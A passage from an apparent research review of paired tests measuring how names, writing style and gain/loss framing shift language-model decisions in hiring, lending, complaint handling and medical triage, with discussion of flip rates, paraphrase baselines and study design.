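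Many of those rewrites added claims that the applicants had not made, so they were not equivalent framings. A check against the original résumés found no support for 37% to 74% of the rewritten sentences. Replacing or removing the unsupported content undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in how well the résumés matched the postings. But even then, more than a third of the original top five lost their places, so checking that every statement is true would not make such a ranking stable.

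Pappalardo used similarity scores as a stand-in for commercial screening software, which may combine them with other criteria. Still, if honest rewording can move a candidate out of the top five, anyone testing the effect of names on this kind of system needs a paraphrase baseline for ranks as well as for yes-or-no decisions.

### Why the results point in different directions

The studies differ in their models, tasks, files and identity cues, often all at once. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that tests presenting one applicant at a time have found both favouritism towards minority applicants and penalties against them, so the format alone cannot explain the disagreement. Comparisons within one study are more useful because researchers can change one factor and hold the others constant.

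The choice of model can change which group is favoured. When Gao and colleagues gave different models the same files and prompt, the race gap ranged from 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding ones. The evidence that newer models differ systematically from older ones is weaker, because GPT-3.5 favoured opposite groups in two studies.

Developers' attempts to remove bias could explain why many models favour women and minorities. After a chat model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to give desirable answers. Gaebler and colleagues write that this step helps prevent openly discriminatory output but may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. None of these studies ran the same paired test on a model before and after the extra training, which would be needed to test this explanation.

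Bias also varied with the task. The models Rozado tested clearly favoured women when comparing two CVs but showed almost no preference when scoring the same CVs separately. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favoured some groups when comparing candidates for a job but penalised the same groups when setting salaries one candidate at a time.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's own test, no group difference in scoring, yes-or-no decisions or ranking remained statistically significant after correction. The yes-or-no shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gaps larger than about half a point. The five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more capable than many in Gao and colleagues' panel, but the test used only 12 base résumés. The result is good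 evidence that these models treat names about equally on those résumés, and weaker evidence about other jobs.

Rewording the instructions seems to matter less than changing the information about the job in the prompt. When Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompts, the gaps changed only slightly. But in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that adding realistic details, such as an employer's description of its culture, could produce gaps in models that had seemed fair with simpler prompts. A test with a short prompt like Gao and colleagues' may therefore miss a bias that appears in use.

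The contrast between embedding models and chat models is harder to interpret. Embedding models do not get the same training in how to answer people, so they might keep more of the associations in the text they first learned from. But Wilson and Caliskan's study also used different files, measures and models from the chat studies. Running the same résumés through both kinds would show how much of the difference comes from the type of model.

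### Loan applications

In the best-known test of lending, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang took real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. They asked models whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans.

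A model can react equally strongly to every applicant's race and still show a larger gap among weaker applicants. Suppose a racial label lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.5 for everyone. An applicant with a 95% chance of approval drops about 3 percentage points, to 92%, while an applicant with a 50% chance drops about 12 points, to 38%. A lender that tests only strong applications could therefore miss most of the harm.

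Vohra and Ravikiran found no such penalty in their lending test. They put 40 names on each of 12 invented credit files. The five models approved 56% of the applications, so the files were not all obvious approvals or rejections. No difference between racial groups or between men and women was statistically significant after correction.

The two results are compatible. The mortgage experiment used earlier models and real applications, and it measured interest rates as well as approvals. It also varied race directly, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran relied on names, which they acknowledge may be a weak signal. Twelve credit files also cannot represent the range of risks a lender sees. A lender should still test its own system despite the null result, and it should test interest rates separately from approvals, because two applicants can both get a mortgage and still pay very different amounts for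 it.

For interest rates, the average signed difference within pairs corresponds to the directional gap, and the average absolute difference corresponds to the flip rate. If half the pairs differ by +0.2 percentage points and half by −0.2, the average signed difference is zero, but the edit still changes every applicant's rate.

### Complaints about banks and lenders

Priest's study of rewritten complaints provides the most detailed evidence on how writing style affects a financial decision, though the decision is how to resolve a complaint, not whether to lend. The study's 36 styles combine two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three social classes. The main test used 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier exploratory work, and Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance.

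The three systems chose among no action, a correction without payment, and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single choice. The third, a commercial model called Jev, returned a probability for every option.

Complaints in the older, college-educated and higher-class styles received slightly more generous remedies. In the main test, the largest gap in monetary remedies was 0.47 percentage points, between the college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini's decisions. When Priest combined the main test with 2,000 exploratory complaints, the largest gap rose to 0.84 points, between GPT-4o-mini's high-class and low-class styles. That gap is small in absolute terms, but monetary remedies were rare, so complaints in the low-class style were about 8% less likely to receive one than those in the high-class style.

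Individual decisions varied more. The table compares pairs of versions of the same complaint. For Jev, Priest set the cut-off so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model named in brackets. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that a version that was awarded money would have been denied it in another randomly chosen style.

| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs with different monetary decisions | Winning versions that would lose in another style |
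|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev (GPT-4o-mini) | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev (GPT-5-mini) | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

The last column is half the share of pairs that differ, since either version could be the one awarded money, divided by the share awarded money. For GPT-4o-mini, this is 1.9 / 8.6, or 22%. The overall disagreement rate is only 3.8% because most complaints receive no money in any style, but the wording matters far more often for customers who do receive money.

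The writers' supposed backgrounds explained very little of this instability. In Jev, the system mentioned earlier, the writer's profile explained 1.6% of the variation, the choice of rewriting model 47%, and the order of the options and random noise 12%. Another 39% was specific to the individual rewrite. Most of that is probably ordinary paraphrasing, but it could include effects of the profile that appeared with only one rewriting model.

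Changed facts do not seem to explain much of the instability either. For 40 complaints, Priest removed every rewrite that had different dollar amounts or that either of two independent auditors had flagged for an important factual change. The share of pairs with different monetary decisions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. The auditors often disagreed, so some changed facts probably remained.

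Priest did not test race, sex or dialect, and real customers' letters might produce larger or smaller gaps than the models' imitations.

The positive controls described earlier show that the systems did not ignore the complaints, so that cannot explain the small group gaps. Changing the relevant facts had an effect 49 times the largest group gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. These ratios do not measure stability, because decisions that flip in opposite directions cancel out in the group gaps. GPT-5-mini had the highest ratio, but it also changed its monetary decision between styles most often.

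## What paired tests found in medical triage

Most of the models tested give nearly the same triage priority when only the patient's race or sex changes, and the differences that appear favour different groups in different studies. Other details can matter more, such as a label saying that the patient is homeless, a friend's opinion or a chatty style of writing. Several of these studies also asked doctors for the right answer, so their results show whether a changed decision was also a mistake.

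### Thirty-two descriptions of the same patient

One of the largest tests, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports that half the cases were real and half invented, and that one version of each was a control with no background.

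The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients with high incomes and no further tests for patients with low incomes. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated.

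An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives the size of the differences for each question. It used 500 invented cases, 23 backgrounds and a control. For each model, the researchers took the absolute difference between each group's average score and the control's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged these differences over the groups.

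| Question | Lowest average difference | Highest average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Which further tests? | 0.3% (Gemma-2-9B) | 1.2% (Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2-72B) |
| Where to treat the patient? | 1.0% (Gemma-2-27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 2.2% (Gemma-2-9B) | 25.0% (Qwen-2-72B) |

Random variation alone could produce some of the smaller figures. Suppose a model ignored the patient's background but changed 10% of its answers to the urgency question at random between runs. With 500 cases, its average difference would still be about 1.1%. Omar and colleagues did not repeat any runs, so they could not subtract this variation.

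But it cannot explain a figure like 25%. The nine models combined also showed a small effect in a consistent direction. They called Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients urgent 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the control.

### Which differences a clinician could defend

The mental health recommendations are the hardest to defend. In one case, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended no mental health assessment for the control patient but recommended one when the patient was, for example, gay or transgender. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for an assessment. GPT-4o often justified its recommendation by citing higher rates of mental health problems in these groups. Those rates could justify a short screening questionnaire for every patient, but not referring only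 some patients with a strained back for an assessment.

In four of the five cases that Omar and colleagues list, including the back pain case, describing the patient as heterosexual had the same effect. Mentioning sexual orientation at all may therefore account for part of the difference. Testers need a label for the majority group, as well as a control with no label, to separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of mentioning it.

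The higher rate of hospital admission for homeless patients is easier to defend. A doctor might reasonably admit someone with pneumonia who has nowhere warm to recover, and discharge a patient with the same symptoms who has a home. A tester could therefore label a pair that differs only in housing as dependent or agnostic, depending on the illness. Income, by contrast, does not change whether a head injury needs a scan. A patient may decline a scan because of its cost, which is a reason to discuss the price but not to omit the scan from the recommendation.

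Some of these patterns may not hold for other symptoms. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 invented cases of dizziness, running every version ten times. The models recommended mental health referrals 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients and brain scans 4.0 points more often for patients with low incomes, both the opposite of what the earlier study found. A hospital therefore can't correct for a known bias by adjusting every recommendation for a group by a fixed amount.

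### Sex and race in real emergency records

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from the public records of 205 emergency patients. They removed records with too much missing information, then wrote twelve versions of each remaining record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models rated each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) at temperature 0.

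The largest gap they highlight was in GPT-4o-mini, which rated Native Hawaiian women 2.38 on average and White men 3.05, about two-thirds of a level less urgent. The three models with a significant difference between the sexes all treated women as more urgent. The DeepSeek model in Young and Matthews' test more often treated men as more urgent.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect here. Llama-3.1-70B also had a significant effect of race, but its averages for the twelve groups differed by at most 0.06 of a level. Lee and colleagues write that every model showed significant bias, but their results show no significant effect of sex, race or the combination of the two for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini.

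When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. The two figures may not cover the same patients. The twelve averages for direct answers all match whole numbers divided by 65, and those for step-by-step answers match whole numbers divided by 129, which suggests that each set covers only some of the 190 patients in the test. Reasoning did not help every model. GPT-4o showed a significant effect for combinations of sex and race only when it reasoned first.

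### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 30 medical scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote each scenario once with symptoms and history only, and once with added findings such as blood tests, which made 60 descriptions. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Testing each description under all 16 combinations produced 960 answers.

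ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels. Level A meant the patient could stay at home and watch the symptoms, B that a doctor should see them in the coming weeks, C that a doctor should see them in the next day or two, and D that they needed emergency care immediately. Three doctors set one correct level for 30 of the descriptions and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other 30, which the study calls edge cases.

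Race and sex had no significant effect. Among clear cases that needed level C or D, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients (rated them less urgent than the doctors did) in 19 of 112 answers, compared with 16 of 112 for White patients. The difference is 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +14, so the test could have missed a gap large enough to matter to patients.

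The whole difference of three answers matches the difference for a single description, a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), with test results included. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in four of the eight Black versions and one of the eight White versions. With so few answers, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 28% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain in their supplement that the prompts stated race only for Black patients, so this test has the same weakness as one that uses an unlabelled control.

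Comments from other people had a clearer effect. Some of these comments raised a false alarm, though most discussion of the result concerns reassurance such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In edge cases, ChatGPT Health shifted to a different triage level in 8 of 240 answers without a comment (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). Whether such a comment is relevant depends on the tester's rule, but 30 of the 32 shifted answers stayed within the range that the doctors accepted. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, so the study is better evidence that comments make the advice unstable than that they make it not urgent enough.

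Some irrelevant information had a much larger effect. One patient reported weeks of suicidal thoughts and had considered taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 versions without test results, and in none of the 16 versions that added normal blood tests. In another scenario, involving a patient whose antidepressants had failed, the banner appeared in all 16 versions with test results but only 7 of the 16 without. Normal blood tests have no bearing on whether a suicidal patient needs a helpline, and their effect looks arbitrary because it went in opposite directions in the two scenarios.

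### How many emergencies it missed

The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 answers to emergency cases, or 51.6%. All 64 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added scenarios for stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 new answers. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate is 17%, although the model may have changed before the later tests.

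In the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the same reviewer objected that 960 prompts are not 960 tests if the variations barely affect the answers. This is right for the emergency rate, because sixteen versions of one asthma attack provide precise information about that attack but very little about other emergencies.

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that searches medical sources before answering. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. Comments from other people had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.08, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.88), whereas the odds ratio for ChatGPT Health's shifts in edge cases was 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

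OpenEvidence may be safer for these patients, but the comparison of missed emergencies still depends on the same two scenarios. It also recommended seeing a doctor for 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 65% for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence declined to choose a triage level in 65 answers, all for less urgent cases described by symptoms alone. Testers have to decide beforehand whether to count a refusal in one version of a case and an answer in the other as a flip.

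### Changing how the model has to answer

The most detailed criticism of the test is about its answer format. In Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. The prompt required the model to answer with a single letter, using only the information provided, and did not let it wait for answers to its own questions.

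In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 original descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used only the basic version of each description, without the changes to race, sex or comments. They also had a model rewrite the descriptions as a patient might phrase them, and a doctor checked that the facts and urgency had stayed the same.

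| Wording | Answer | Correct on all 60 descriptions | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the share of missed emergencies tripled. In the patient-style version with free text, every answer counted as a miss still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer advised the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two language models then converted this advice into a single letter, often C.

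These results do not show that the newer models are safer than ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health made one error on the same four basic emergency descriptions, but four cases are too few to compare with 16.7%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that asking for a different format may have changed the advice as well as its score. Doctors also disagree about the standard. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay these patients, but the doctor who checked the newer models' answers did not think that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department.

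The two language models that converted free text into letters disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style answers. In a paired test, such disagreement can create flips even when the advice is the same. Testers who use free text should therefore measure how often converting the same answer twice produces different letters.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested later models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its 150 answers, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In the 50 high-risk answers, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The questions differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the figures don't measure how much models have improved since January.

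### Typing errors, tone and uncertainty

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested four models on patients' messages after changing the style but not the medical facts. The nine kinds of change included typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain wording, colourful language and the removal of the patient's gender. MIT News reports that suggestions to manage at home rose by 7% to 9% across all nine, and that colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for women, even after the researchers removed all mention of gender.

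An increase after every kind of change could mean that the models react to any change to the text, rather than specifically to anxious or careless patients. A paraphrase baseline would help distinguish these explanations. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of the related MedPerturb data, only colourful writing had a clear effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and only on the smaller model.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether doctors are more stable than models. It collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. It counted the majority view of three physicians who read the original case as the correct answer. GPT-4o matched that answer on 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient wrote in a colourful style. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy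 fell by 15.9 points.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. Averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' figure is not a fair comparison, because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' answers were stable. The models' losses are still informative, because the models changed their answers on cases where the new wording did not change the physicians' majority answer.

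Altered messages led to more advice to stay at home in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study they mostly made the models more likely to recommend unnecessary care. A clinic that switched models could therefore have fewer patients wrongly told to stay at home but more unnecessary appointments.

### Borderline cases and the headline rate

A small influence changes a decision only if the model was already close to choosing something else. Tessler and colleagues found that differences between patient backgrounds were largest when the diagnosis was unclear and shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. The ChatGPT Health results point the same way, since comments shifted answers in edge cases but did not increase under-triage in clear ones. This comparison is less exact because Ramaswamy and colleagues counted any shift in edge cases but only under-triage in clear cases.

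The overall flip rate can therefore depend heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose a comment from a friend flips a model's decision in 1% of clear cases and 12% of borderline ones. If 100 of 1,000 test cases are borderline, the overall flip rate is 2.1%. If 500 are borderline, it is 6.5% for the same model. Half of the descriptions in the ChatGPT Health test were edge cases, and 24 of those 30 lay between levels C and D. A hospital with a smaller share of borderline patients should expect a lower flip rate. Testers should report clear and borderline cases separately, so that a hospital can weight the two rates by its own mix of patients.

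"Borderline" can mean that doctors would accept either decision or that the model is close to changing its answer, and the two do not always coincide. The doctors agreed that the patient in the ketoacidosis case with test results needed the emergency department, but ChatGPT Health gave that answer in only 11 of 16 versions. Flips on such a case are more dangerous than flips between two acceptable levels of care. Testers can find these cases by running each original file several times and looking for answers that vary even though the doctors agree.

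A low flip rate can also come from a consistent mistake. ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient without test results to wait for a doctor's appointment in 15 of 16 versions. By the study's standard, its advice was wrong far more often for this patient than for the one with ketoacidosis. Yet comparing every version with every other gives a flip rate of only 12.5% for the asthma patient, against 46% for the patient with ketoacidosis.

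## Decisions under gain, loss and narrative wordings

A model can also change its decision when the file contains no hint of anyone's group. Stating a chance of success as a chance of failure changed the advice of seven recent models in about a third of comparisons, although it rarely turned a "yes" into a "no". Other tests have found larger effects, but some of those tests also changed the facts. Models that reason before answering seem steadier when they can calculate the answer, and less so when the question calls for judgement.

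### The same odds as success or failure

The cleanest of these tests is FrameBench-HPS, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. In each of its 240 scenarios, a user is considering a risky step, such as starting a treatment or signing a legal settlement. The chance of a good outcome is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and is worded in three ways: neutrally, as a gain and as a loss. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

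In one pair, the user is deciding whether to invest $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome. The loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Everything else is identical, including the final question, "What should I do?"

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). Only 42 comparisons (0.63%) switched between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 comparisons, the recommendation was uncertain in the gain version and "no" in the loss version. In another 681, it was "yes" in the gain version and uncertain in the loss version. These two patterns make up 92% of the changes, and in both, mentioning failure made the advice less favourable.

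| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

How much these changes matter depends on what an organisation does when the model answers "uncertain". If it goes ahead only on a "yes", the wording would change its action in 11% to 13% of the comparisons. If it goes ahead unless the model answers "no", the figure is 20% to 22%. If it sends every uncertain case to a human reviewer, the figure is 32.4%. The 0.63% figure counts only complete reversals, so it understates how often the wording would change the action under all three policies.

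To check whether the changes were random variation, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each version three times on three of the models. Two runs of the same version gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, while runs of the gain and loss versions differed 34.3% of the time. Rerunning the same text doesn't measure the effect of harmless rewording, but such rewording should push advice in both directions about equally, and nearly all the changes between the gain and loss versions went the same way. The neutral version could provide a better baseline because it also states the chance of success, in slightly different words from the gain version.

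The explanations also changed. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which version each came from. They judged that the loss responses presented the step as riskier (3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55, compared with 3.23). The models' own risk ratings rose most when the odds were poor, by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 points at 80%.

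None of this shows which recommendation was right. Most scenarios leave out how much the user stands to gain or lose, so "uncertain" is often a sensible answer. The user also writes the sentence about the odds, so mentioning failure could reveal their own doubts.

### Letting the model read more

Wording might matter less if a model had more facts to go on. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested this with four invented emergencies: a disease outbreak, a threatened reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The model had to choose between a sure option that would save a third of what was at risk and a gamble that would save everything or nothing. Each emergency had a gain version and a loss version. Before choosing, a model could open either none or up to two, three or four of seven information cards on topics such as cost,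 timing and side effects.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between how often each model chose the safe option in the gain versions and in the loss versions. Each gap is based on 120 gain runs and 120 loss runs, except that one run is missing for GPT-4o.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
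| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, all six models gambled much more often when the prompt described losses. Two cards reduced the gap in every model, but further cards increased it again in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3. Chandramouli and Gernand treated a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval was within 10 points of zero, a standard that 2 of the 18 results with cards met.

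Even the reductions may not mean that the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards give reasons to avoid the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time in the gain versions, so the cards could make a large difference only in the loss versions. This would close the gap even if the wording mattered as much as before. The task format also changed, because models without cards answered immediately while the others had to pick cards first. An experiment with equally strong cards for both options and the same two steps throughout would separate these explanations.

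For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak topic. Without it, neither model's gap with cards was larger than 3 points. The outbreak closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, and the models may have learned a typical response to that problem from their training text. The two versions of the outbreak may also differ in meaning, because one says that 200 of 600 people "are saved for certain" without mentioning the other 400, while the other says that 400 will die.

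Testing only one version of each text could also have given a misleading result. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of the four original scenarios, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. With no cards, the size of the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model.

### A vote described in two ways

Wang and Zhang (2026) found an even larger effect across 82 models in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. In their imaginary vote, everyone chooses option A or option B, and those who choose B die if too few others do the same. They described the vote in two ways and gave each description to each model 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first description and 68.8% with the second. Anthropic's Claude models refused or gave no clear answer in about a quarter of their runs, but otherwise chose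 A every time with the first description and B every time with the second.

Wang and Zhang call the two descriptions logically equivalent, but each leaves out a different outcome. This table shows what a reader learns from the exact words.

| Your choice | Majority choice | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | You survive | Not stated |
| A | B | You survive | You survive |
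| B | A | You die | You die |
| B | B | Not stated | You survive |

The first description states that anyone who chooses A will survive, but not that a majority for B would save anyone. The second states that a majority for B saves everyone, but not that those who choose A survive if most people choose it. It also omits the case of an exact tie, although that hardly matters in a vote of all humanity.

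Most readers would probably fill in the gaps correctly. Wang and Zhang do the same in their table of outcomes, which leads them to conclude that the two descriptions are equivalent. But a model that takes the text literally has good reason to answer differently, because only the first description guarantees that A is safe, and only the second gives a clear reason to think that choosing B could help other people.

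The difference of 64.5 percentage points therefore reflects changes in both emphasis and information. A fairer pair would list all four outcomes in both descriptions and change only their order or tone. The test also used only one pair of texts, and even with 82 models, another pair might produce a much smaller difference.

### Retelling a case

Real files often include a narrative written by a caseworker, nurse or lawyer, who chooses what to emphasise. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 cases for testing whether this emphasis affects a model's decisions. The cases come from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court judgments and conflicts between a person's duties. The model chooses between two options, then chooses again after the case is rewritten in one of three ways.

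*Value-tinted narration* retells the situation so that one value, such as security or personal freedom, seems more important. A *temporal slice* describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. *Narrative vividness* describes one option as a lively scene. The table gives the flip rates for three small models, with the rate for an ordinary paraphrase in brackets.

| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
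|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, which matches their overall figure for the Llama model. The overall figures for Mistral and Qwen are 21.9% and 32.3%. Much of this is ordinary instability, since paraphrasing alone flipped 11% to 23% of decisions. Value-tinted narration raised the flip rate 15 to 26 percentage points above the rate for paraphrasing, and temporal slices raised it 7 to 18 points. Vividness had no additional effect.

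Hwang and colleagues also designed the rewriting to reverse each model's decision. They first recorded which option the model preferred, then wrote the new version to favour the other one. The results show how often an account slanted against a decision can overturn it. Ordinary accounts should cause fewer reversals, because some would support the model's first choice.

The rewording probably also changed the facts. In a dilemma about sacrificing a child, the original describes an action that "could prevent a future disaster that might extinguish human civilization". In the value-tinted version, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is the only way to prevent it. Someone could reasonably refuse in the first case and agree in the second. In an example about moderating a social media post, "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea", which removes the claim that the post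 does harm.

Temporal slices have a similar problem. One example changes a plan to meet a community's "immediate needs" for food and shelter into a plan to meet its "enduring needs", which is a different plan for a family without food tonight. In medical triage, timing is often the fact that should settle the decision. Temporal slices flipped 55% to 79% of the triage decisions, compared with 12% to 42% for paraphrases, but some of those flips may have been correct.

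Hwang and colleagues had a language model score how well each rewrite preserved the facts, and the average was at least 4.4 out of 5 for every kind of rewriting. But a rewrite could pass with a score of 3, which allowed one or two minor details to change. They also instructed the model not to count a shift in timing as a factual change. The child and community examples both received full marks, so the check missed the changes that matter most here.

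Vivid retellings usually come closest to equivalence, and they had no more effect than paraphrasing. The two kinds of rewriting that were more likely to alter a relevant fact had larger effects. FRAGILE is therefore good evidence that slanted accounts can sway small models, but weaker evidence that emphasis alone can. Reviewers could label every pair under a stated rule about relevance, then recalculate the flip rates using only the invariant pairs.

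### Models that reason before answering

Some evidence suggests that newer reasoning models have largely overcome gain-loss effects. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles. The conversational models, which usually answer directly, were highly sensitive to whether the gambles involved gains or losses, but reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not.

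This seems to contradict FrameBench-HPS, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 33.4%. But the two studies define framing differently. One of Ge and colleagues' choices is between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain win of 3,500. The loss version is between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. These are different cases, because one involves winning money and the other losing it.

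Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it switches options between the two versions. The gamble wins or loses 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average, which is more than the certain amount, so a model that compares averages takes the gamble when winning and the certain loss when losing. Reasoning models came close to doing this throughout. This shows that they can apply one rule to gains and losses, but not that they give the same answer when only the wording changes.

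The prompts also differ in what a model can calculate. Ge and colleagues provided every amount and probability, or a list of past outcomes from which to estimate them. The startup scenario in FrameBench-HPS gives a probability but no amount for the possible profit, so the model can't calculate an answer and has to judge whether a 60% chance is good enough. This difference is probably the main reason Gemini 2.5 Pro looks stable in one study and unstable in the other.

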